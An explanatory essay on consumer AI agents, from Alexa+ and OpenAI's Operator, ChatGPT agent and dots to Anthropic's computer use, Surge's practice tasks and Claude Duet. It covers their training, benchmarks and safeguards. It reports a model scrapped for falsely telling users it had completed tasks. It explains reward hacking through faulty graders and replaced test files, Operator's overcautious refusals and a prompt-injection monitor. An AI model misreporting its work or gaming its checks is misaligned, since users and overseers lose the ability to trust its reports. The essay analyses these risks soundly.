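Amazon said in early 2026 that people talked to Alexa+ two to three times as often as they had to the old version, and that few had switched back. Hood (2026), in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, praises its more natural conversation and its better connection to Fire TV, Amazon's television system. But more conversation can mean more follow-up questions and corrections, and Amazon's figures include people who received the upgrade on a speaker they already owned, whether or not they wanted an agent.

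Martin Thalberg, a German reviewer with several Echo devices, switched Alexa+ off after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he wrote that Amazon had made Alexa smarter but spoiled what used to work well. He had used it for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio, and for those he said it "didn't have to be profound". *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) describes other users' reports of strange behaviour since the recent software changes. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) lists faulty performance, but also privacy and intrusive advertising, which don't concern the model.

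Thalberg's reaction makes sense if one counts the errors a household would see. Suppose a family gives Alexa 20 simple commands a day and asks it to book something once a month. If the new version gets 97 percent of the simple commands right and the old one got 99 percent, the family has 12 more failures a month in exchange for one booking. OpenClaw also made mistakes, but it did not make existing tasks less reliable, because its users had installed it to do things that nothing else did for them.

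A shortage of good models held Alexa back until 2024, but Amazon could fill that gap sooner than Apple did by using Claude from Anthropic, in which it had already invested billions of dollars. After that, the harder problem seems to have been making an unpredictable model fast and dependable enough to replace software that people used dozens of times a day. The organisation Eric described probably made both problems worse. It is harder to say how well Alexa+ performs as an agent. Amazon has reported that customers shop and look up recipes with it more often than before, but seems not to have published how often it succeeds when they ask it to book a table, a car or an oven repair.

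## OpenAI from Operator to ChatGPT agent to dots

Apple and Amazon had to fit better models into assistants that people already relied on. OpenAI had good models, but ChatGPT plugins could reach a business only if somebody built a connection to it. Operator, released in January 2025, didn't need such a connection because it relied on computer use to click and type on ordinary websites. OpenAI followed it with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and with dots, its always-on personal agents, in September 2026.

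OpenAI has described some of the training behind each product, enough to give an idea of how much the company relied on human demonstrations and how much on practice with graded tasks.

### How Operator used a screen

The model behind Operator combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). After each screenshot, the model wrote out its reasoning about what to do next, using earlier screenshots and actions as well, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. It repeated this until it judged that the task was finished or that it needed the user, for example to enter a password.

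The first screenshot of a restaurant's booking page might show a calendar open to the wrong month. The model would reason that Friday falls in the following month and click the arrow, and the next screenshot would show whether the month had changed. Because the model had written down what the click was meant to do, it could check the new screenshot against that.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says supervised learning taught the model to read screens and click accurately, and reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. The data came from public datasets, web crawls and human trainers who demonstrated tasks on a computer. OpenAI did not say how many demonstrations it collected or which stage used them, though they fit supervised learning best.

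Demonstrations come before practice because they spare the model a long random search. A model clicking at random on a 1,000-by-800-pixel screen would hit a button 100 pixels wide and 30 pixels high about once in 270 attempts, while a recorded click shows it immediately where the button is. Demonstrations are a poor way to teach recovery from mistakes, but a model practising on its own makes plenty of mistakes and can learn which corrections work.

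### What Operator could do

OpenAI reported results on three benchmarks. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a whole computer, including its files and desktop programs. In one task, the user has the slides for the first week of a programming course and wants the PDFs for the other weeks in the same folder under their original names. WebArena uses working copies of websites, while WebVoyager uses live ones such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps.

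| Benchmark | Operator's model | Best earlier model using a screen | Best earlier web-only agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

Operator's model did much better than earlier models that worked through a screen, but on websites it only matched or barely beat agents built specifically for browsing. Its main advantage was that one method worked for both websites and desktop programs. The high WebVoyager score is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, since OpenAI itself described most of those tasks as relatively simple.

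The prompt for the lecture slides also said that nobody would be watching and that the model should not ask for confirmation. OpenAI had trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation, so the benchmark measured how well the model worked alone, which Operator mostly didn't allow.

OpenAI also tried everyday requests ten times each, and the results varied widely.

| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
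|---|---|
| Create a shopping list of seven items in a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda and check whether it is gluten-free | 9 |
| Find a concert hall in London, with hints on using the website | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall without the hints | 3 |
| Format text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle that meets several conditions | 3 |

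Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates. A model with a true success rate of 75 percent would still succeed in all ten about once in every 18 sets of attempts. But the difference between the shopping list and the townhouse search is too large to be luck. The list required the same simple action seven times, while the search combined a budget, floor area, number of rooms and energy-efficient design, and some of these conditions may not have had their own filter.

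In the concert hall example with hints, the user gave exact hours and told Operator to check the filters section. A consumer who knows the website well enough to write that could probably do the search without help.

OpenAI said the model had trouble with the text editor because it struggled with interfaces it had not used much in training. If that is right, a pretrained model's general knowledge of websites did not carry over completely to using them, and practice on a wide range of sites mattered. This supports the loose form of the claim, although OpenAI did not test the explanation by comparing models trained with and without that practice.

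### Mistakes, and the cost of preventing them

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. In the other five, the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

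At that rate, somebody who gave Operator two tasks a day would face a serious or hard-to-reverse mistake about every ten days. OpenAI therefore trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On a test of 607 risky tasks, it asked 92 percent of the time when it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent, which would mean one such mistake about every hundred days. That reduction depends on the user reading each confirmation carefully enough to notice a wrong date or recipient.

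The drawback is that supervision takes time. Suppose a task takes the user $t$ minutes without help, the agent completes it with probability $p$, and the user spends $s$ minutes giving instructions, checking and approving. If the agent fails, the user has to do the task anyway. The agent saves time on average only if

$$s + (1-p)\,t < t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < p\,t .$$

If an errand takes five minutes by hand and the agent succeeds 58 percent of the time, the agent saves time on average only if the user spends less than 2.9 minutes on it. A couple of confirmations fit easily within that limit. The success rate for the townhouse search is 30 percent, so even if the task takes 20 minutes by hand, the limit is only six minutes, and the user still has to check whether the results meet the conditions.

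On email and other sensitive sites, Operator also used "watch mode", which paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This made sense for safety, but it removed most of the reason to delegate email, because the user's time $s$ then included the whole run. Operator could save time only if it was enough faster than the user to make up for its failures.

Other safeguards also made Operator less useful. It declined banking transactions altogether. On a standard test of needless refusals, it avoided refusing in only 55 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made it cautious for the first release.

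Another model watched for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or email to mislead the agent. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from OpenAI's own testing, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If these false alarms were spread evenly, they would have stopped about 15 percent of 50-screen tasks.

These figures partly explain why Operator was not viable for ordinary users. It made too many serious mistakes to be used without close supervision, and the need for supervision made many errands hardly worth delegating. OpenAI called Operator a research preview and at first released it only to subscribers in the United States on its most expensive consumer plan.

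In May, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3, a stronger reasoning model, and trained the new version on safety data about when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Which purchases Operator should check with the user depends on what users want, so human judgements were probably hard to replace in this training, but OpenAI did not say whether the data included preference comparisons.

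### Why OpenAI combined Operator with deep research

A member of the Operator team analysed users' prompts and found that many asked for research as well as action, along the lines of "Research this trip for me, then book it," Casey Chu recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Operator was poor at reading long articles. Deep research, which came out two weeks after Operator, read them well but could not fill in forms. OpenAI merged the two teams, and the combined team built ChatGPT agent.

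The new agent had a virtual computer with a fast text browser, a visual browser like Operator's and a terminal where it could run code and call other services. All three shared the same files. Edward Sun, another member of the team, gave the example of reserving a restaurant table. The agent would read about restaurants in the text browser, then switch to the visual one to look at photos of the food and check which tables were free, because the availability section of a page often works only in a full browser.

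Operator's safety tests had already shown that working through a screen could limit a model. Operator succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts to create a Bitcoin wallet, while GPT-4o, the model it was built on, succeeded in 86 percent in the original version of the test, which did not use a screen. Operator tended to read long strings of characters from the screenshot instead of copying and pasting them, and it got characters wrong. More training might have corrected this habit, but using a terminal avoids the problem.

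ChatGPT agent could also work for longer without the user's attention. One task, a financial model of OpenAI with a slide deck, took 28 minutes, and Chu had seen another take an hour. If the user can leave for most of those 28 minutes, they spend less time supervising. Users could also interrupt the agent, correct it or take over its browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, it asked permission before "actions of consequence" and was available to Plus subscribers from the start.

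### What the team said about training

Sun said OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent with the same reinforcement learning technique as o1, its first reasoning model. The team gave the model all the tools and a set of hard tasks, and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it when to use which tool. Chu described this as locking the model in a room and letting it experiment.

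Isa Fulford, who had worked on deep research, said the method needed very little data, a "minuscule" amount compared with pretraining. Sun added that OpenAI could reliably improve the model on any task whose results it could grade. Taken alone, these remarks suggest that a good model, some graded tasks and a lot of computing power are enough, with little need for human demonstrations.

Chu added, however, that reinforcement learning could work only once the model could complete basic tasks. The team had spent two or three years getting models to understand a web page and its visual elements, and ChatGPT agent built on that work.

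World of Bits had lacked such a starting point, so its agents rarely had a success to learn from. GRPO has the same weakness, because it learns only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. With a success rate of $q$ per attempt, the probability that a group of eight contains at least one of each is

$$1 - (1-q)^8 - q^8 .$$

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than one group in a hundred is useful. The share rises to 57 percent at a success rate of 10 percent, and to 99 percent at a success rate of 50 percent. OpenAI has not said that it used GRPO, but any method that rewards only completed tasks has much the same problem.

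The demonstrations described in Operator's system card probably helped provide this starting point. The card also thanks OpenAI's human trainers: "without them this work would not have been possible". Fulford's minuscule dataset was therefore added to earlier demonstrations and other post-training, so it can't show whether OpenAI needed them. DR Tulu began by imitating a stronger model instead of people, and a large enough pretrained model might need fewer examples of any kind. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the demonstrations.

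A small number of tasks can also produce a lot of experience. Sun said that training involved "hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at the same time", all visiting the internet. Chu, in the same conversation, said "thousands of VMs, maybe", so the number is uncertain. If an attempt took half an hour, 100,000 machines would complete 200,000 attempts an hour, and 5,000 machines would complete 10,000. Even the lower figure exceeds the 6,209 demonstrations that people recorded for WebGPT. People could select the tasks carefully because there were few of them, and the model produced most of the experience it learned from.

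The machines were also hard to run. Websites went down or limited the number of visits, and Sun said that training sometimes failed. Neither more human data nor a better algorithm would have solved these problems, and they may be one reason such training came so late.

Grading outcomes also misses some unwanted actions. Fulford pointed out that an agent asked to buy something might buy a hundred different options to make sure the user was satisfied. A program that checked only whether the right item had arrived would count this as a success. OpenAI therefore added safety training, permission requests and a monitor that could stop a suspicious run.

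When an interviewer asked how the model had become good at working with users over several turns, Sun answered that the team had focused mostly on completing tasks from start to finish. The model's conversational skill may have carried over from OpenAI's earlier chat training, which included human preferences. If so, those preferences helped ChatGPT agent without OpenAI having to collect comparisons of its actions.

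### Few people kept using ChatGPT agent

Chu said the agent had become much more accurate at filling out forms, but that choosing a date in a pop-up calendar "still needs a bit of work". Fulford called date picking the hardest task of all. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that books tables and flights.

The Information later reported that ChatGPT agent had about four million weekly users soon after its launch and fewer than one million within months. Some of the early use came from curiosity, but people who found the agent useful for errands would have had little reason to stop. OpenAI had trained it specifically to act, given it a full set of tools and offered it to millions of existing subscribers. Training a model to act was therefore not enough to keep most users at the level of reliability OpenAI had reached in mid-2025.

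Later scores on LifeVal, a set of 169 everyday tasks that OpenAI published in November 2026, suggest that the models still had a long way to go. OpenAI's *LifeVal* says the tasks range from finding childcare to managing finances and government paperwork. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), an article on a Korean developer forum, reports the results at a very high reasoning setting.

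| Model | LifeVal score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6% |

GPT-5.2 came out several months after ChatGPT agent and still earned only about half the available reward. The agent's original model would probably have done worse. So usage may have fallen simply because the agent failed too often.

The scores are average rewards over repeated attempts, which may differ from the share of tasks a model finishes. OpenAI also used LifeVal for a year to track its models and decide what to improve, and trained them for tasks involving browsers, computer use and connections to other services. Models improved with a particular test in view usually gain more on that test than elsewhere, but a rise of 31 points in about a year is still large.

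### What dots do differently

In the July 2025 interview, Fulford said that users still had to start every task, and that a future agent should do things without being asked. Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, are its first large attempt at this. Each dot is a persistent agent with its own name, cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements, budgeting and scheduling among the intended uses.

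A dot keeps working after the conversation ends. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Another dot looks for apartments that match a budget and preferences, a task similar to the search that Operator completed three times out of ten.

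When a dot starts a task without being asked, the user spends no time giving instructions. The user would probably never have checked the price of the television again, so the dot doesn't have to be quicker than a five-minute errand. If it finds nothing, the user loses little. An agent could be useful for this kind of work with much lower reliability than booking a flight requires, as long as it doesn't interrupt too often and asks before it acts.

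OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, also says that dots use feedback to learn the user's preferences and the standard of work the user expects. This feedback is a sort of preference data, though it serves one user and comes after the model's training. A wrong memory may be hard to remove, because users can't delete a dot's memories individually, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026).

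### The model behind dots

Dots first ran on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the model's training run was its largest so far, using more than 100,000 graphics processors, and the first in which other models played a significant role in supervising the training (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). 9to5Mac quoted a passage in which OpenAI mentioned "targeted training for professional environments" for computer use.

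This is less detail than OpenAI gave about Operator, and the company seems not to have published how much of the training relied on demonstrations, human judgements or graded tasks. In 2021, contractors both demonstrated browsing for WebGPT and judged its answers. By 2026, OpenAI was using models for at least some of the supervision, though people may still have written the tasks and the standards that those models applied.

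Astra also works faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 is a later version of the test used for Operator, but its tasks are different, so these scores can't be compared with Operator's 38.1 percent.

On LifeVal, however, Astra scored only 0.6 points higher than GPT-5.6, which cost about half as much to run. Most of the measured improvement in everyday tasks had therefore come before the model OpenAI chose for dots. Dots mainly added the ability to keep working in the background, remember the user and stay connected to the user's apps.

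OpenAI decided against using a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The day before the launch, it announced that it had scrapped Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a Platformer newsletter report. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Sam Altman did not mention the scrapped model on stage.

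For an agent that works unattended, falsely reporting success is worse than failing often. If the agent admits that it failed to book a table, the user can try again, but a user who is told the booking succeeded won't learn otherwise until they reach the restaurant. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that newer models are not automatically more suitable for assistants, since a model that is able to complete tasks may still not report its results honestly.

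### Early reviews, cost and usage

The first reviews were favourable. Casey Newton of Platformer was more impressed with dots than with the rival agents he had tried, though he described his testing as limited. His dot declined an invitation to a radio show that clashed with his schedule, and drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy. It also helped to complete an insurance broker's form by finding a lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. ChatGPT plugins could not have done a task with so many steps across several sources.

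Ortiz (2026) writes in *Dots opens up* that she had been one of the biggest sceptics about agents and had rarely found a helpful use for one. After she set up a dot on her phone, it began sending her observations that "honestly amazed" her, though she had given it no instructions. A reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* praised his dot for spotting something he had missed.

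These are a few technology journalists' impressions from the first two months, and the praise is mostly for noticing things and for office work. They are weak evidence of how often a dot books the right flight. OpenAI's own scores cover errands more directly, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a comparable test of dots.

Cost held dots back more visibly than ability did. At first, the cheapest consumer plan that included them cost $100 a month. Altman told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used them. In early November, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said a wider release would depend on a breakthrough in efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

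OpenAI then began sending some of the dots' work to cheaper models. It also released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's own measurement does harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. On 2 December it added dots to the $20 Plus plan. If a user's dot cost $100 a month to run on Astra, the same work would cost about $14 at the lower rate, which is less than the plan's price. But OpenAI has not published the real costs, and Forlini reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, so the new price does not prove that the subscription covers the cost of running dots.

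Dots still need supervision, but less than Operator did. American Plus subscribers can now let a dot pay through ChatGPT's Wallet if they approve each purchase. A dot can sign in to websites through a password manager, so the user no longer has to take over the browser to enter a password. A new screen shows what each dot is doing and lets the user stop or redirect it. Users have these controls while the dot works, whereas watch mode stopped Operator whenever the user looked away.

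OpenAI has extended dots to more people, a better sign than plugins or ChatGPT agent gave at a similar point. But it doesn't seem to have said how many people use them or how many keep using them after the first weeks. According to 송, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, so dots could quickly reach a very large audience. The same article puts AI's share of Black Friday payments at under 1 percent, which suggests that shoppers still rarely let any assistant complete a purchase.

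## Anthropic's computer use, and the trade in practice tasks

Three months before OpenAI released Operator, Anthropic gave developers a version of Claude that could use a computer. Anthropic reported in *Developing a computer use model* that it had trained Claude on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and that Claude had generalised from them surprisingly quickly. This seems to count against the idea that assistants had to wait for large collections of human data.

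AI developers now also buy practice tasks from outside companies, which recruit people to invent and solve them. These tasks show more clearly how much human work goes into training an agent and what can go wrong.

### What Claude learned from simple programs

Anthropic said it wanted to teach Claude general computer skills instead of building a separate tool for each task. The model, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked at screenshots and worked out how many pixels to move the cursor before each click. Anthropic had to train it to count pixels accurately, because language models are often bad at counting and a small error can put the click on the wrong button. For safety, the company kept Claude off the internet during this training, so it could not practise on live websites. Claude could still turn a written request into a series of steps, and it sometimes tried again when something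 went wrong.

Facebook had expected to need a separate collection of requests for each kind of errand M ran, from ordering flowers to renting a car. If practice in a text editor also helps a model fill in a web form, a developer doesn't need new recordings for every program.

A few programs can still supply a great many examples. Anthropic did not say how many times Claude practised, or whether people demonstrated the tasks first. It said the work built on earlier training in tool use and in reading images, and took "a great deal of trial and error". Anthropic added the calculator and text editor tasks late, to a model that had already been through a lot of post-training, much as OpenAI later did with a small set of tasks for ChatGPT agent.

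The result was also far from useful to consumers. Claude completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use that OpenAI later used for Operator. The next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7 percent, and people generally score 70 to 75 percent. Claude could not drag or zoom, and it could miss notifications that appeared between screenshots. While Anthropic was recording launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

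The same model did better when it could call tools. On TAU-bench, a test of simulated customer service in which the model looks up and changes records through tools, it scored 69.2 percent for a shop and 46.0 percent for an airline, according to PPC Land. The comparison is rough because OSWorld's tasks are different, but working through a screen was probably a large part of the model's difficulty there.

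### How far later models improved

| Model | Released | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | OSWorld | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | OSWorld | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 66.1%, with partial credit |

Anthropic (2026) gave Sonnet 4.6's score when it bought Vercept, a company that had worked on how AI systems can see and operate ordinary software. Opus 4.8's score comes from gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, and Fable 5's from a Steel.dev leaderboard that collects developers' own results. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of the original test, and OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks, so Fable 5's lower score does not mean it was worse than Opus 4.8.

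Sonnet 4.6 scored about as well as people typically do. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says New AI Model Is Better at Using Computers* (2026) reports that Anthropic still placed it behind the most skilled people. The newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026 with better vision and other improvements, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Partial credit makes scores on OSWorld 2.0 look better than they would to a user, who may get some value from a half-completed spreadsheet but needs a booking form to be submitted to reserve a table. When Snorkel AI, which helped create the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on it, the model scored 62.7 percent with partial credit and 27.3 percent when only fully completed tasks counted, according to Steel.dev. The 65.7 percent that OpenAI reported for Sol also included partial credit.

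Estimating the success rate per step shows roughly how much Claude had to improve after 2024. If an OSWorld task takes 15 steps and every step has to succeed, a score of 14.9 percent implies a success rate of 88.1 percent per step, because $0.149^{1/15} \approx 0.881$, while a score of 72.5 percent implies 97.9 percent. On this estimate, the first computer-use model already got most individual actions right. To reach Sonnet 4.6's score 16 months later, Anthropic had to eliminate more than four-fifths of the remaining errors.

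Subscribers got computer use later than developers did. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude in Chrome, an extension that operates the user's browser, reached everyone on the Max plan in November 2025 and the other paid plans in December. Pro and Max subscribers could let Claude control the rest of their computer from March 2026, 17 months after developers first could. VentureBeat reported that the feature worked about half the time in the first hands-on tests.

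The December version of the extension also let users record themselves doing a repetitive browser task so that Claude could learn to do it. Even a model that had scored well on general tests could therefore benefit from a demonstration, at least to learn how a particular person works.

Anthropic does not seem to have published how much computer-use data it collected for the later models. Better vision and longer reasoning probably also contributed to the rise. The 2024 model is therefore good evidence that a developer doesn't need data for every program, and that a first version can be added to a strong model with little extra training. It is much weaker evidence that so little training could have produced a dependable version.

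### Inside a practice task

Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI are among the companies that recruit people to produce training data for AI developers. Surge says that training and testing shifted in 2025 from rating single responses to assessing multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools. Developers need practice environments for this.

One of Surge's environments is Corecraft, an imaginary online shop for computer parts. The model plays a customer support agent, with tools for searching records of customers, orders and support tickets. People who know this kind of work create the records and tasks from their own experience. In an easy task, the model has to find how many refunds there were in July 2025. In a harder one, the system has flagged the processor, motherboard and memory in an order for a gaming computer as incompatible, and the model has to find the cheapest solution.

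Another task concerns a product recall. The model has to list the customers who ordered a particular product in August 2025 and whose orders are fulfilled, paid or pending. Surge's reference solution has three steps:

1. Search the products by name to find the product's ID.
2. Search the orders for that ID, covering all three statuses.
3. List the customers.

The model can't skip the first step, because the order search takes an ID rather than a name. The reference solution shows that the task can be done with the tools provided, and it helps people see where an attempt went wrong. A grader doesn't have to require the same steps, and one that required them would fail a model that found another valid route.

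Surge does not describe how it grades answers in Corecraft, but a simple grader could compare the model's list with the correct one. Suppose 12 customers belong on the list, of whom seven have fulfilled orders, three have paid orders and two have pending ones. If the model lists only the seven with fulfilled orders, a grader that requires the complete list scores the attempt 0. A grader that gives partial credit for each correct customer scores it $7/12$, or about 0.58.

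Now suppose the model tries the task eight times, and the training algorithm is GRPO, which compares each score with the group's average. The differences from the average would be:

| Result | Attempts | Strict grader | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 customers | 3 | +0.63 | +0.41 |
| Only the seven with fulfilled orders | 3 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| No customers | 2 | −0.38 | −0.59 |

With the strict grader, training discourages both kinds of failure equally, although one attempt got much further than the other. Partial credit gives the better attempt a higher score, but it can also reward an incomplete list. If six of the eight attempts found seven customers and two found nobody, the incomplete list would score 0.15 above the average, and training would reinforce a search that leaves out paid and pending orders.

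A developer can reuse a task like this thousands of times, which a recorded demonstration doesn't allow. Surge gives no price for Corecraft and doesn't say how many people built it or what it paid them, so any estimate of the labour is a guess. If an expert needed three hours to write, solve and check each task, a thousand tasks would take 3,000 hours, compared with about 5,100 for WebGPT's human data. If a model then attempted every task 64 times in each of ten rounds of training, it would produce 640,000 scored attempts, about a hundred times the number of demonstrations that people recorded for WebGPT. The developer would also have to pay for the simulated shop and the computing power to run it.

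On these assumptions, practice tasks greatly reduce the human work needed for each trajectory, but they still depend on people who know the job. A mistake by one of them affects every attempt at the task.

### Nine models in the same shop

In 2025 Surge tested nine models on 150 tasks in Corecraft. OpenAI's GPT-5 was clearly first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second, well ahead of the rest. Surge then read the trajectories and grouped the models by their most typical weakness.

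| Typical weakness | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and planning | GPT-4o, Mistral Medium, Nova Pro | Entering "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| Adapting when a step fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Max | Treating an empty search as proof that the shop doesn't sell a product |
| Keeping to the facts of the task | Kimi K2 Turbo and, less often, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Searching for orders from 2024 instead of 2025 |
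| Common sense | GPT-5 | Failing to recognise a customer's complaint as a return |

In the recall task, Nova Pro and Mistral Medium skipped the first step and entered the product's name where the tool required its ID. GPT-4o found the ID but then searched only for fulfilled orders. In another task, it searched for high-priority support tickets by entering "high" in the status field, although the tool had a separate priority field. Surge considers such mistakes typical of models not trained to act as agents. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o further before using it in Operator.

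The middle group usually made a sensible plan but failed to change it when it didn't work. One customer wanted to know whether two graphics cards from a brand called Vortex Labs would fit her computer. Both Gemini models and Qwen3 Max searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database listed the brand as "VortexLabs", and reported that Corecraft did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing at first, but it tried other searches.

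Claude's mistakes show why the ability to recover from errors only partly makes up for inaccuracy. While looking up a customer, it made up an email address, then corrected itself after the search failed. In another task, it listed two tickets as high priority although the records marked them as normal. No tool returned an error this time, and the mistake went into the final answer.

GPT-5 generally used the tools correctly but misinterpreted what it found. Surge had asked it which tickets in the category "other" were really returns. In one ticket, a customer asked for a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier, so the request had to be a return, not a cancellation. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but left it out of its answer.

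Surge has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells practice environments. It also built this one, wrote the tasks and chose which failures to describe. The models differed in size and age, so the ranking doesn't show how much training them to act helped. All nine are also more than a year old. The individual mistakes are more convincing than the ranking because readers can check them for themselves, as with the use of "gold" as a customer's ID. They are also consistent with GPT-4's trouble with ChatGPT plugins.

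### What a faulty grader teaches

Suppose the person who wrote the recall task had made GPT-4o's mistake and put only the seven customers with fulfilled orders in the reference answer. The strict grader would then give the incomplete list 1 and the complete list 0, the same score as an empty list. In the group of eight attempts above, the incomplete lists would score 0.63 above the average and the complete lists 0.38 below it. With enough practice on such tasks, the model would learn to leave out five customers who should have heard about the recall.

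Random grading errors do less damage. If a grader wrongly rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of incorrect ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for an incorrect one by

$$(1-a) - b .$$

If both error rates are 10 percent, the difference is 0.8 instead of 1. Training still favours correct answers, though it may need more attempts. Errors that always reward a particular behaviour are more dangerous, because reinforcement learning makes that behaviour more common.

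A simplified model of the process shows how quickly this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in average reward between a shortcut and ordinary work, and let $\eta$ be the size of each training update. Each update then multiplies the odds that the model takes the shortcut by

$$e^{\eta \Delta} .$$

Suppose the shortcut always passes, ordinary work passes 40 percent of the time, and the model at first takes the shortcut in 2 percent of attempts. With $\eta = 0.1$, the shortcut accounts for half of all attempts after about 65 updates and 98 percent after about 130. Someone who read 30 trajectories at the start would have a 55 percent chance of missing it.

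In TMax's command-line tasks, the shortcut was to replace the test files. An assistant that books restaurants could report a reservation it had not made if the grader read only its final message.

Even well-known tests contain many faults. According to gentic.news, developers fixed more than 300 bugs when they rebuilt OSWorld, which has only 369 tasks, in July 2025. One task can have several bugs, and the count does not show how many changed a score. Laboratories had been reporting OSWorld results since at least October 2024, so outsiders had plenty of time to find its faults. Practice tasks that companies sell privately get much less scrutiny.

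People can also disagree about the right answer. One Corecraft customer asked for the best graphics card under $900 and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 took this as a request to change the account name, so it never looked up the discount she was entitled to. Surge counted this as a failure of common sense because the customer was probably identifying herself, but it conceded that the sentence is ambiguous on its own.

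Surge's reading is reasonable within the exercise. But even if the grader matched the author's intention perfectly, a model that practised on many such tasks might learn to open a customer's records for anyone who typed the customer's name. That habit would be a serious privacy problem outside Corecraft, in a shop that had not already checked who was asking.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic's personal agent came later than its rivals'. On 21 October 2026, the company opened a preview of Claude Duet to a waitlist of Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Duet competes with OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, which were already popular with consumers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026). Both plans included Duet at no extra charge, whereas dots at first required a plan costing at least $100 a month.

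Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents Duet as an app for professionals and small business owners. Each morning it sends users a short summary of the most important items in their connected apps, and it messages them during the day only when something needs attention. Users can also ask it to schedule meetings, prepare sales forecasts or build web apps. According to a report from The Verge in Slashdot's *Anthropic Takes On Muse With Claude Duet* (2026), Duet has a virtual machine with a browser, and it asks the user before any big step, such as sending a payment or deleting something.

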